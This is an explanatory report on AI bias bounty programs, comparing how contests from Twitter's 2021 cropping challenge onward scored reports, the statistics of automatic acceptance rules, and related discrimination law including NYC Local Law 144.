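A report can show a serious harm even when the system works as its designers intended. After winning, Kulynych gave the example of an algorithm that spreads clickbait to maximize engagement. Judges could give such a report high marks for damage, affected users and likelihood, but the company has no bug to fix because the harm comes from the goal it chose. Kulynych also warned against treating every ethical concern about algorithms as bias.

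Twitter's rubric had no criterion for whether the company should crop pictures automatically at all. If a submitter showed that the algorithm favoured younger faces, the natural response would be to make it treat older faces equally. That would not address the objection that software should not decide which person in a photograph matters most.

Twitter had largely accepted the second complaint before the challenge began. It later explained that it had reduced its use of automatic cropping because the choice of crop "is best made by people". Its own research and public pressure led to the more important decision, which was to reduce automatic cropping. The bounty collected further evidence about an algorithm the company was already withdrawing.

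That also made the challenge relatively safe for the sponsor. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, praised the experiment but called the target "relatively unimportant". The algorithms that ordered users' timelines and targeted advertisements stayed closed. Costanza-Chock argued that bounties are only a small step, and that companies also need regulation, outside auditors and internal teams that check each stage of development. Participants in a workshop on queer perspectives also doubted that bounties could be used to question whether a system was legitimate.

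A sponsor could ask judges, separately from the score, whether any repair would be enough. Few companies would promise to withdraw a product on a panel's recommendation, but they could promise to publish the recommendation and reply to it. That would at least keep reports of harm that no repair would fix from being treated as requests for a small correction.

### What later contests scored

Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found five programs, all run by American organisations. Twitter was still the only company to have held one on its own AI tool, although the market research firm Forrester had predicted that many large companies would follow in 2022. The table compares Twitter's challenge with the later contests that had published prizes.

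| Contest | What earned points | Prize money | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Type of harm, adjusted by multipliers | $7,000 | Winners and findings, no scores |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Accuracy of a model, equal accuracy across groups, handling of noisy images, efficient code | $16,000 | None that Kucenko and colleagues could find |
| US Defense Department, 2024 | Evidence of biased answers from a language model | $24,000 | The winner's findings |
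| Humane Intelligence, first challenge, 2024 | Number and variety of violations, or accuracy in predicting them | $9,900 | Winners |
| Humane Intelligence, second challenge | Accuracy in recognizing extremist images | $10,000 | Winners |
| Humane Intelligence, third challenge | An essay, an analysis of data or a tool for recommending sites, all on tree planting | $10,000 | Seven winners |

The Defense Department's contest was the most similar to Twitter's. Its Responsible AI division worked with Bugcrowd and ConductorAI. For a month and a half, members of the US public could question an open-source language model through a chat window, without needing to write code. They looked for answers that favoured or discriminated against legally protected groups in situations relevant to the department.

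First prize was $9,000, second $5,000 and third $2,000. Everyone who passed a qualification stage received $250, and the remaining $8,000 in the pool would have covered 32 such payments. These payments rewarded competent work even if it did not win, while most of Twitter's submitters received no such reward.

The winner, Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!" The list of protected groups made part of the judges' work easier, because submitters did not have to argue that pregnancy or sex deserved attention. The judges still had to decide when an answer was discriminatory. The department published a brief containing its rubric, but Kucenko and colleagues could not open it, so they could not say how the judges weighed one kind of discrimination against another. They also found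 no trace of a second bounty that the department had announced.

Bugcrowd began selling a private version of this service in 2024. It pays selected researchers more for more severe biases, using its own severity ratings, but the customer sets the scope and the severity scoring with Bugcrowd's guidance. The customer can therefore decide in advance which biases will earn higher payments.

### When accuracy takes the place of judgement

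A later contest made grading simpler by asking for something a computer could check instead of reports of harm. In 2022, the founders of the nonprofit Bias Buccaneers, who had also organised Twitter's challenge, supplied 15,000 computer-generated faces and asked participants to build a model that labels each face's skin tone, age group and perceived gender. Participants earned points for accuracy and for similar accuracy across groups.

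This meant judging whether a system's labels were correct instead of whether the system was harmful. An entry could earn full marks for sorting faces by perceived gender, even though many people object to any system that does so. A more accurate model might do more harm if someone used it to single out people. The scores could not reflect that, because the organisers had already decided that the labelling was worth doing.

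There is little evidence that the contest had a lasting practical effect. A profile published by OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory for innovation in government, mentioned early commitments to hold at least two more bounties in 2023, but Kucenko and colleagues found no later challenges and no announcement of the contest's winners.

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by Chowdhury, used both kinds of grading. It planned ten challenges and based the first on data from the 2023 DEF CON red-teaming contest. Participants chose one of three subjects (factual errors, bias, or answers that could mislead a user) and one of three levels of difficulty.

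Beginners looked for gaps in the data, proposed new categories to fill them, and, for each category, wrote five prompts that would produce harmful answers. Staff graded the prompts on their variety and the number of violations they produced, and the winner in each subject earned $800. Intermediate participants generated artificial data to fill the gaps, for a prize of $1,000. The violation count, like an attack success rate, depends on who decides that an answer is a violation, even though it looks more objective than Twitter's multipliers. A mild stereotype also counts as much as a dangerous falsehood unless someone gives them different weights.

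At the advanced level, participants built a model to predict whether a prompt would lead to a violation. Humane Intelligence tested these models on data that participants had not seen. It scored them on accuracy and on the F-score, which combines the share of predicted violations that are real with the share of real violations that the model finds. The prize was $1,500 in each subject.

In the second challenge, run with the counterterrorism company Revontulet, participants built models to recognize extremist propaganda in images. The more advanced participants also altered images to try to fool their own models. The score again depended on matching the labels in a holdout set.

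This makes grading fast and repeatable, and a participant who doubts the score can in principle check the calculation. But the labels now contain all the contested judgements. Suppose a holdout set has 1,000 images and reasonable people disagree about 100 of them, such as cartoons that mock extremists by copying their symbols. A model that classifies the other 900 correctly could score anywhere from 90% to 100%, depending on how many of the disputed labels it matches. If the leading models are only a point or two apart, those 100 images could decide who wins.

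Rewarding agreement with a company's labels is acceptable for some purposes. A counterterrorism company with a settled policy, for example, may only want a model that applies it. But this is a poor way to find out whether the policy itself is wrong, because a participant who noticed that the labels treated one group's religious symbols as extremist would lose points for building a model that disagreed.

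Accuracy scores also favour people who can build models. The winners of the second challenge came from fields such as AI engineering, security engineering and quantum computing. Kucenko and colleagues found that winners across the programs mostly had quantitative backgrounds, even where anyone could enter. AJL had warned against valuing technical skill over the knowledge of community advocates, who may be better at recognizing a harm but unable to write a program that predicts it.

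Humane Intelligence opened its third challenge to people with other skills. The challenge, run with the Indian Forest Service, was about software that recommends where to plant trees. Participants at one level wrote a position piece on whether such recommendations were fair and how people could contest them. These essays shared $3,000 in prizes, as did the beginners' data analysis, while the working recommendation tools shared $4,000. Essays on fairness can't be scored against a holdout set, so someone had to read the arguments and decide which were best.

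## Can a mathematical rule decide which reports are paid?

Humane Intelligence used holdout sets, data kept from participants, to score whole models. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) uses one to score reports of bias. A program checks each report, works out what it is worth and repairs the model, all without a judge. The method suits models whose predictions can be marked right or wrong, such as a prediction of whether a person has a job.

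### Certificates of sub-optimality

A submitter sends in two pieces of software. The first, g, defines a group by classifying any person in the data as a member or not. The second, h, is a replacement model that the submitter claims makes fewer errors on the group than the deployed model does. If the claim is true, Globus-Harris and colleagues call the pair a certificate of sub-optimality.

Because g is a rule and not a list of failures, the sponsor can apply it to new data to see whether the flaw is systematic. Without h, submitters could report groups on which no model does well, such as blurry photographs for image classifiers. A high error rate on such a group doesn't show that the deployed model could be improved.

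The sponsor doesn't have to list the groups in advance. A group can be as simple as "women" or as obscure as one defined by the output of another machine-learning model.

A report's score is μ × Δ, where μ is the group's share of the population and Δ is the fall in the group's error rate when h replaces the deployed model. If a group makes up 5% of the population and h cuts its error rate from 30% to 10%, the score is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. In a population of 100,000, the group has 5,000 members, and errors about them fall from 1,500 to 500, a drop of 1,000, or 1% of the population.

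The score therefore equals the fall in the model's overall error rate, which is why Globus-Harris and colleagues base payment on the score. The error rate can't fall below zero, so the sponsor knows the maximum cost in advance. If the error rate starts at 20% and the sponsor pays $1,000 for each percentage point it falls, the program can cost at most $20,000.

The product gives lower scores to reports about small groups, as Twitter's multiplier for people affected did. A report about a group of 0.5% with the same fall in errors scores only 0.001. If the sponsor sets ε, the threshold for improvements it wants to catch, at 0.01, this report will probably earn nothing. Even if the deployed model were wrong about every member of the group and h were right about all of them, the score would be only 0.005.

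Submitters can combine groups that are too small to pass the threshold alone. Since g can be any rule, one report could cover ten separate groups of 0.5% with the same gain and score 0.01. But somebody has to find all ten, and the payment for each is small. A sponsor could instead pay a flat sum for every accepted report, which would still keep the total bounded, but reporting a group below the threshold on its own would still earn nothing.

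### Updating the model

Once the program accepts a report, it updates the system so that model h makes predictions for people in group g and the old model makes them for everyone else. After several updates, the system is a list of groups, newest first, and each person's prediction comes from the model paired with the first group on the list that includes them.

Each update lowers the overall error rate by μ × Δ. If every accepted report scores at least ε, the number of accepted reports can't exceed the initial error rate divided by ε. With an initial error rate of 20% and ε = 0.01, the limit is 20.

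Groups can overlap, so one update may undo another. Suppose the first accepted report improves predictions for women and the second improves them for people under 25. The second replacement model might do better on young people as a whole but worse on young women, which could raise the error rate for women again. After each update, the program compares the new model with its earlier versions on every group it has already accepted. If an earlier version did sufficiently better on women, the program adds a repair that uses that version for women. Repairs also lower the overall error rate, so they count towards the limit on updates.

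The guarantee for earlier groups allows a group's error rate to end up as much as ε/μ above the best rate it has had. When ε = 0.01, that is two percentage points for a group that makes up half the population and 20 points for the 5% group. The 5% group's error rate, which had improved from 30% to 10%, could therefore return to 30% without breaking the guarantee.

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method on US census data, submitting 11 demographic groups one after another, each with its own replacement model. Repairs were common, and the order of submission affected which reports passed. On a task of predicting employment in New York, the program accepted the reports on men and on women in one order. In another order, it rejected both but accepted reports on four groups that it had rejected in the first, including Asian and middle-aged people. The two final models had almost the same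 overall error rate, but their error rates for Black people differed by 6.5 percentage points. In a bounty, a report could go unpaid because an earlier one had already produced most of the gain.

### Reusing the holdout set

So far the example assumes that the sponsor knows the true values of μ and Δ. In practice, the program estimates them from the holdout set and accepts a report if its measured score is at least three quarters of ε. If the set is large enough for every measured score to be within a quarter of ε of the true score, the program accepts every report with a true score of at least ε, and every report it accepts has a true score of at least half of ε. In the example, the program may accept or reject reports with true scores between 0.005 and 0.01. The guaranteed limit on accepted reports rises from 20 to 40, because each might bring a true gain of only 0.005.

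A holdout set becomes less reliable as people use it repeatedly. A submitter could send in many random groups, note which ones passed by luck, and combine them into a group that scores well on the holdout set and nowhere else. To limit this, the program tells submitters only whether it accepted each report. Since it can accept only a limited number, there is a limit to how many different histories of acceptances and rejections can occur. The holdout set has to be large enough to give reliable answers under all of them. Globus-Harris and colleagues show that this number of records, n, is enough:

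n ≥ 65 ln(2U/δ′)/ε³

Here U is the maximum number of submissions and δ′ is the highest chance of a wrong answer the sponsor will tolerate. For 10,000 submissions and a 5% chance of a wrong answer, ln(2U/δ′) is about 12.9. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 840 million records, more than twice the population of the United States.

The table shows where this number comes from. The first two rows use the proof's starting point, a standard bound that assumes nobody learns from earlier results.

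| Submissions | ε | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen in advance | 0.01 | 1.2 million |
| 10,000, all chosen in advance | 0.01 | 4.1 million |
| 10,000, each able to depend on earlier results | 0.01 | 840 million |
| The same, with repairs | 0.01 | 1.3 billion |
| 1 million, each able to depend on earlier results | 0.01 | 1.1 billion |
| 10,000, each able to depend on earlier results | 0.001 | 840 billion |

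Accepting a hundred times as many submissions adds only about a third to the requirement. Catching smaller improvements increases it far more. To pay for the 0.5% group in the example, the sponsor would have to lower ε to about 0.001, which multiplies the requirement by a thousand.

These are worst-case figures, and later work has reduced them. Globus-Harris and colleagues noted that adding random noise to the check could cut the data required by a factor of √(1/ε), or about ten in the example. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) develops such a method, adding noise to the comparison of μ × Δ with the threshold. Halving ε then takes a little under six times as much data instead of eight. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) reduces this to four times, the best possible rate. However, its algorithm searches for improvements itself, within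 sets of groups and models of limited complexity, so its guarantee doesn't cover everything the public might submit.

A newer rule for accepting changes is closer to what a bounty needs. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that propose changes to themselves and test each one on the same data. Their rule, REUSE, also reveals only whether a change is accepted, and it requires stronger evidence as the number of tests and acceptances grows. They tested it with a language model that proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, using evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 records. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under competing rules were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes, and the final systems performed almost as well as the best alternatives.

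The REUSE formula requires far fewer records for the worked example. Suppose the report on the 5% group is the 10,000th submission and the program has already accepted 20. The report would need somewhat more than 70,000 records to pass reliably. Much of the difference arises because REUSE accounts for how often the two models give different results. In this example they can differ on at most 2% of the population, while the older formula allows for much more variation. REUSE also gives a weaker guarantee, since an accepted report need only improve the model by some amount, however small. Still, the comparison suggests that a sponsor with a large dataset could run such a program without hundreds of millions of records.

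The number of quality measures the program uses also matters. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied test sets that score models on several criteria and let users choose how to weight them. In the worst case, the data needed grow exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit that depends on the number of submissions. A new model that isn't the best overall may still be the best under some weighting, so results reveal something about the hidden data more often.

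Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two existing models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the feedback showed only new records on a single overall score, the final entry came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials on average. The figure rose to 95% when the feedback showed task-by-task results for every entry that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. A bias bounty that reported results on several fairness measures might have the same weakness. Ordinary participants may do much less damage than a deliberate attacker, since an earlier analysis of more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, found little sign of severe overfitting.

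### Two classroom experiments

None of the five bias bounties that Kucenko and colleagues found used this method. The evidence from people using it comes from university classes. Globus-Harris and colleagues ran a pilot in 2022 with 83 undergraduates in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania. To save time, they gave each team its own copy of the software, which showed the holdout results for every attempt. The pilot therefore tested how people look for certificates, but not whether the holdout protection works or how teams affect one another.

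One of the most successful teams made 15 updates and cut its model's error rate from 28.0% to 16.7%. The first two updates, which covered men and women, produced all but 0.3 percentage points of that gain. Since those groups included everybody, the team had in effect replaced a weak starting model with a better one. At a threshold of 0.01, the program would have paid for the first two updates and none of the rest.

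Some of the reports that would have gone unpaid look more like discoveries of bias. The team found that the model was wrong 23% of the time about people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business, and cut this to 15%, but this group made up only 0.2% of the data. The last group, which the team found by training a model to predict errors, made up less than 0.1% of the data. Its error rate fell from 56% to 32%.

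*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the next experiment, a 2023 class in which 139 students in 45 teams (the abstract says 46) spent just over a month improving one shared model that predicted people's incomes in the southern United States. The organisers used 15% of the dataset's 485,906 records, about 73,000, to check submissions. Each team also had a private model, which counted more towards its grade.

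The teams submitted 6,914 pairs, but the program accepted only 20 updates to the shared model, from 11 teams. The shared model started out fairly accurate, which left less to find than in the pilot. Excluding one team that had automated its submissions, the acceptance rate was 26% for groups that students chose by hand and 14% for those they found with automated searches.

The final shared model beat every team's private model. Its error on fresh test data was 17,010.49, compared with 17,012.32 for the best team. These figures are probably root mean squared errors in dollars, the measure named in the assignment, although the paper calls them squared errors. If so, the shared model was ahead by less than $2 on a typical error of about $17,000. On the data used for checking submissions, it had been ahead by about $48. Most of its lead disappeared on fresh data, which suggests that some of the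 accepted updates had fitted chance features of the checking data. After each accepted update, the organisers told every team how much the error had fallen, which is more information than the theory allows them to reveal.

The team that automated its submissions sent in 3,137 of the 6,914 pairs, accidentally overloading the server and leaving other teams in a long queue. Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend daily limits, which would also slow overfitting and encourage people to check their work before submitting it. Some students seem not to have checked theirs. Of the 222 pairs that covered the entire dataset, 42 used complicated conditions that happened to include everyone. All 95 pairs that mentioned hearing difficulty selected people without it, perhaps because the students misread the census codes.

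Automatic checking also creates security problems. Because g and h are software, the sponsor has to run strangers' code on a machine that holds the hidden data. The organisers ran it in isolated environments and scanned it for suspicious instructions. The scan also rejected harmless submissions from students who had used a different version of Python or its packages.

The organisers also had trouble choosing the acceptance threshold. When they replayed the contest, a higher threshold made the final model less accurate, and a lower one led to overfitting. They suggest trying several thresholds with trusted users before a program opens. A trial would help with accuracy, but the threshold also determines how small a group can be and still earn a payment, and a trial can't settle what that minimum should be.

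Early submitters had an advantage. One team made the first seven updates, and later teams found it harder to improve the model. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest raising rewards as the contest goes on. This would compensate people for harder searches, but payment would no longer match the fall in error, and the sponsor would have to cap its spending separately.

### Pooling complaints instead of building models

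To include people who can't program, Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest tools that would build g from a user's examples and train the replacement model h automatically. Another approach needs no replacement model and instead uses statistical analysis of many short complaints to show whether one group suffers more than others. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual experiences often make sense only when considered alongside other people's.

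In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) compare each group's share of complaints with its share of the system's users. As complaints arrive, their test flags a group once there is strong evidence that its share of complaints exceeds its share of users by a chosen factor. They tried the test on reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. With a factor of two, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports.

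The test depends on an assumption about how readily people complain. Suppose a group's share of complaints is 1.75 times its share of users. If its members are at most 25% more likely than average to complain at the same rate of harm, their risk of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If they are 75% more likely to complain, they may face no extra harm. Larger groups also trigger the test sooner than smaller ones that suffer equally.

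The larger difficulty for a bounty is deciding whom to pay. A certificate has an author and a measurable value, but one complaint among 69 proves nothing by itself. The sponsor could pay everyone who complained, which would encourage false complaints, or pay only the person who analysed the complaints.

### What the sponsor still has to choose

Globus-Harris and colleagues say their method finds "a narrow form of technical bias". Before the program can calculate anything, the sponsor has to make several choices that people could reasonably dispute.

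Whether a report is paid depends partly on the loss function, which the sponsor chooses beforehand and which sets how much each kind of mistake counts. The worked examples counted every error equally. Suppose a submitter's replacement for a fraud detector catches 30 more frauds but accuses 20 more innocent people. If errors count equally, the replacement makes ten fewer mistakes and may earn a payment. If a false accusation counts as much as two missed frauds, the replacement is worse than the deployed model and earns nothing.

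The rule also treats the labels as the correct answers. Many students in the 2023 experiment looked for errors about women and Black Americans because they expected discrimination to have lowered these groups' pay. But a model that accurately predicts an unfairly low income makes no error, so no certificate can improve on it. Globus-Harris and colleagues say the students confused inequality in society with poor performance by the model. That is correct under the contest's rules, but people who object to using such predictions to set salaries or loan terms had no way to submit that complaint.

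Even an accurate label can reflect an arbitrary choice. In a widely used test of fair machine learning, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (2021) varied this cutoff from $6,000 to $70,000 and found that the models' accuracy and the size of their fairness violations changed substantially.

The sponsor also chooses the data. If a group makes up 5% of a system's users but only 1% of the holdout set, a fall in its error rate from 30% to 10% scores 0.002 instead of 0.01. If the data include only the group's easiest cases, the model may appear to treat the group well. Submitters also can't show that the model would do better with information the sponsor never collected, because h must use the same data as the deployed model. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and point out that if a group's error rate stays high after many people have tried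 to lower it, this is evidence that the sponsor needs better data on that group.

The method also assumes that fairness means giving each group the lowest error rate anyone can achieve for it. People who want equal error rates will disagree. Suppose the best possible model is wrong about 25% of one group and 5% of another. No valid certificate exists for either group, so a submitter who reports the gap gets nothing. But a sponsor never has to treat one group worse to satisfy a report about another. Globus-Harris and colleagues accept that equal error rates may sometimes be the better goal, but argue that a gap in the best achievable rates is often a reason to collect more data or different information.

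## How can a program pay for flaws without choosing one metric?

A sponsor that doesn't want to impose one measure of fairness, as the automatic rule does, can let submitters name their own.

### Claims declared in advance

Under this design, a submitter states the property, the population and the threshold before anyone looks at the hidden data. For the two-group tool, they might claim that, among the people in the sponsor's records, the false positive rate is at least ten percentage points higher in group A than in group B. The sponsor checks the claim on the hidden data and pays if it holds.

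Declaring first stops submitters from searching the results for a gap. Suppose a tool treats two groups identically, and a submitter tests 20 unrelated properties, each with a 5% chance of showing a gap by luck. The chance of finding at least one gap is 64%, but it falls to 5% if the submitter has to name a single property in advance. Declaring first also stops the sponsor from switching to a more flattering measure afterwards. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar concern about auditors, "discrimination-hacking", which means selecting data or models that make a tool look less biased than it is.

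Submitters who set their own threshold will choose an easy one unless the payment rises with it. Suppose the true gap is 15 points and the sponsor pays $100 for each point a submitter declares. The sponsor has records on 1,000 blameless people from each group and requires 95% confidence that the true gap is at least as large as declared. A claim of 10 points would pass about 97% of the time and earn about $970 on average, while a claim of 14 points would pass only about 17% of the time and earn about $240.

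For a language model, the declared population of prompts matters most. Participants at DEF CON chose their own prompts, so even honest results might not apply to ordinary use. A submitter could instead declare a population, such as questions about state laws from people without legal training, and the sponsor could draw fresh prompts from it. Someone would still have to label the answers, so this works best when people can easily agree on the labels.

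Declared claims let the program check whether a gap exists, but not whether it matters. If the sponsor equalized the two-group tool's false positive rates, the program would have to pay for the resulting gap in positive predictive value (PPV). It would also have to pay for gaps that nobody minds, unless a reviewer approved each property before the test. That review requires judgement, but the reviewer would make it before knowing whether the claim will embarrass the sponsor.

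### A separate prize for each metric

A sponsor can also choose several metrics and give each its own prize. Humane Intelligence's first challenge did this. Kucenko and colleagues count nine contests, one for each combination of subject and level, and each subject had $3,300 in prizes. Nobody had to decide whether a false claim about an election was worse than a stereotype. The Bias Buccaneers contest graded entries on accuracy, equality across groups and two other criteria together, so it needed some way of trading one against another. With separate prizes, the sponsor still weights the subjects, though less obviously, by deciding how much money each one gets.

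This works well if the sponsor only wants information, but a sponsor that also wants repairs can end up paying for contradictory ones. Suppose one track pays $1,000 for closing a gap in false positive rates and another pays the same for closing a gap in PPV. The first submitter wins with the earlier repair that cut only the wrong flags in group A, which opens a gap in PPV. A second submitter wins by closing that gap with the original tool, so the sponsor has spent $2,000 and has the same tool it started with.

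Judging every entry against the same frozen version would prevent this cycle, because the original tool has no gap in PPV to close. But if a tool had gaps on both metrics, the two tracks could still produce winning repairs that the sponsor could not deploy together. The sponsor could test each repair on both tracks and publish the results before choosing which to deploy. The results would document the disagreement, but the sponsor would still have to decide what its product should do.

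### Paying for improvements that cost nothing

Under a dominance rule, the program pays for an alternative model that improves at least one disputed metric and worsens none. The rule resembles the certificate of sub-optimality, but it covers several metrics instead of error alone.

Suppose someone finds a version of the two-group tool with a PPV of 90% instead of 80% in both groups and the same false negative rate (FNR) of 20%. Chouldechova's identity gives the new false positive rates (FPR):

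Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.8 = 8.9%

Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.8 = 2.2%

Wrong flags fall from 100 to about 44 in group A and from 40 to about 18 in group B, while the tool still catches the same 560 people. Someone worried about blameless people and someone worried about reliable flags should both prefer the new version. The old false positive rates were 20% in group A and 5% in group B, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 6.7. But blameless members of group A are still four times as likely to be flagged, and no improvement that keeps PPV and FNR equal across groups can change that.

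The sponsor also has to decide whether the rule compares the rates themselves or the gaps between groups. The table shows the results of both versions for the new tool and two of the earlier repairs.

| Alternative | FPR, A and B | PPV, A and B | FNR, A and B | Rule compares rates | Rule compares gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate in both groups | 8.9% and 2.2% | 90% and 90% | 20% and 20% | Pays | Pays |
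| Fewer wrong flags in A | 5% and 5% | 94% and 80% | 20% and 20% | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| Fewer flags of both kinds in A | 5% and 5% | 80% and 80% | 80% and 20% | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

The second repair prevents 75 people from being wrongly flagged and harms nobody, but a rule that compares gaps would reject it because PPV is no longer equal. A rule that compares rates seems better here. With a short list of metrics, the sponsor may have to pay for a harmful repair. If the list included only FPR and PPV, the sponsor would have to pay for the third repair under either version of the rule, even though the repaired tool misses 300 more people in group A. A long list has the opposite problem, because each additional metric gives the sponsor another reason to refuse payment.

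The check also has to allow for chance. An alternative that is truly equal to the deployed tool on five metrics will score slightly worse on each about half the time in a hidden sample. If those results were independent, it would match or beat the deployed tool on all five only about 3% of the time. The sponsor could tolerate a loss of up to one percentage point on each metric, but ten accepted changes could then lower a metric by ten points. Comparing each alternative with the original tool as well as the current one would prevent that.

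Eventually, a model can't improve on one metric without getting worse on another. Models at this point form the Pareto frontier. Suppose nobody can build a tool more accurate than the 90% version. A submitter can then lower group A's false positive rate only by flagging fewer people in that group, which means missing more of the people the tool should flag. Because of the impossibility results, some conflict of this kind will nearly always remain.

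At that point the dominance rule can't determine which model on the frontier is best. Reports about the four-to-one ratio earn nothing, however strongly people object to it, but that doesn't show that the sponsor chose the right model. The rule resolves only disputes in which nobody has to lose, and a well-made product may run out of those early.

### The less discriminatory alternative

US discrimination law uses a similar idea. Under its disparate impact doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the three steps that courts generally follow:

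1. The plaintiff shows that a neutral-looking practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer can respond that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The plaintiff must then prove that there is a less discriminatory alternative, which the employer could find without undue hardship and which serves the same goal with less disparity.

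A winning entry under a dominance rule would look much like a less discriminatory alternative. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), the alternative can't be hypothetical, and there must be evidence that it will reduce the disparity, though the amount of evidence required is contested. A working model that has passed a test on hidden data should be fairly strong evidence. Courts have found that an alternative may involve some administrative expense, but a strict dominance rule that listed cost as a metric would reject a much fairer tool that cost slightly more to run.

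Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no purely quantitative definition will work and that the law has to rely on standards of reasonableness. Hidden data can show whether an alternative works on new applicants, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy an employer should give up for a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues also identify mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently firms can search for alternatives, but find them "weak" in a formal sense, which makes it harder for a firm to argue that searching would be pointless.

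Outsiders face a more practical problem because the straightforward ways of searching for flaws require access to the trained model, much of its training data, or both. A bounty sponsor can provide this access, as Twitter did when it released its cropping model.

The doctrine is now in dispute. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the plaintiff must offer evidence of an "equally effective" alternative with less disparate impact. A strict reading of that phrase is close to a dominance rule, because a tool that was slightly less accurate but far less unequal would not qualify.

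The Justice Department considers the EEOC's interpretation unconstitutional because it allows liability for unequal effects alone and pushes employers towards decisions based on race, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The legal scholars Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the statute doesn't require racial proportionality and that the department's opinion offers no evidence of such pressure, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They add that the opinion doesn't bind the courts.

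The Federal Trade Commission nonetheless ended its disparate impact enforcement in August, in line with other agencies, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. But the opinion left the statute unchanged, and people can still bring private and state-law claims. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A report of a less discriminatory alternative could therefore still matter in a private lawsuit or a state case, even if federal agencies ignore it.

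### Local Law 144 and a metric fixed by law

A lawmaker can also choose the metric, so that neither the submitter nor the sponsor has to. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor must report the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

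The impact ratio does not measure whether the selections are correct. Suppose the two-group tool chose applicants for interview by predicting who would do the job well. It would select 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B, a ratio of 0.4. The version with a PPV of 90% would select about 444 and 178, and the ratio would still be 0.4, although it would make fewer than half as many wrong selections. The law specifies which number an employer must publish, but it leaves open whether employers should aim for equal selection rates or equal accuracy.

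For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither measure reliably detects bias because both miss differences elsewhere in the distribution. For example, two groups of 100 applicants could each have 50 people above the median while all the top 20 came from one group. The impact ratio would be a perfect 1, but an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would see nobody from the other group. Filippi and colleagues work at Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits.

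Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in all. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. About 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the comparison is always with the group with the highest selection rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, so in practice they used one fixed formula to calculate several different metrics.

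Missing data caused more uncertainty than the formula did. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

selected/(applied + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown)/(applied + unknown)

If 20 applicants of unknown sex joined the example of 100 men and 100 women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.67 to 1. Across the audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption, compared with 28% under the assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

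The rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Some auditors used invented applicants. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the scores, so the results could not show how the tool treated anyone.

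Enforcement has been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The New York State Comptroller's auditors placed test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff also found at least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' published audits, where the department had found only one.

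Many employers have published nothing. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under the law, so an outsider can't tell whether those that published nothing are exempt or breaking it. Gerchick and colleagues credit *Null Compliance* (2024) with naming this situation.

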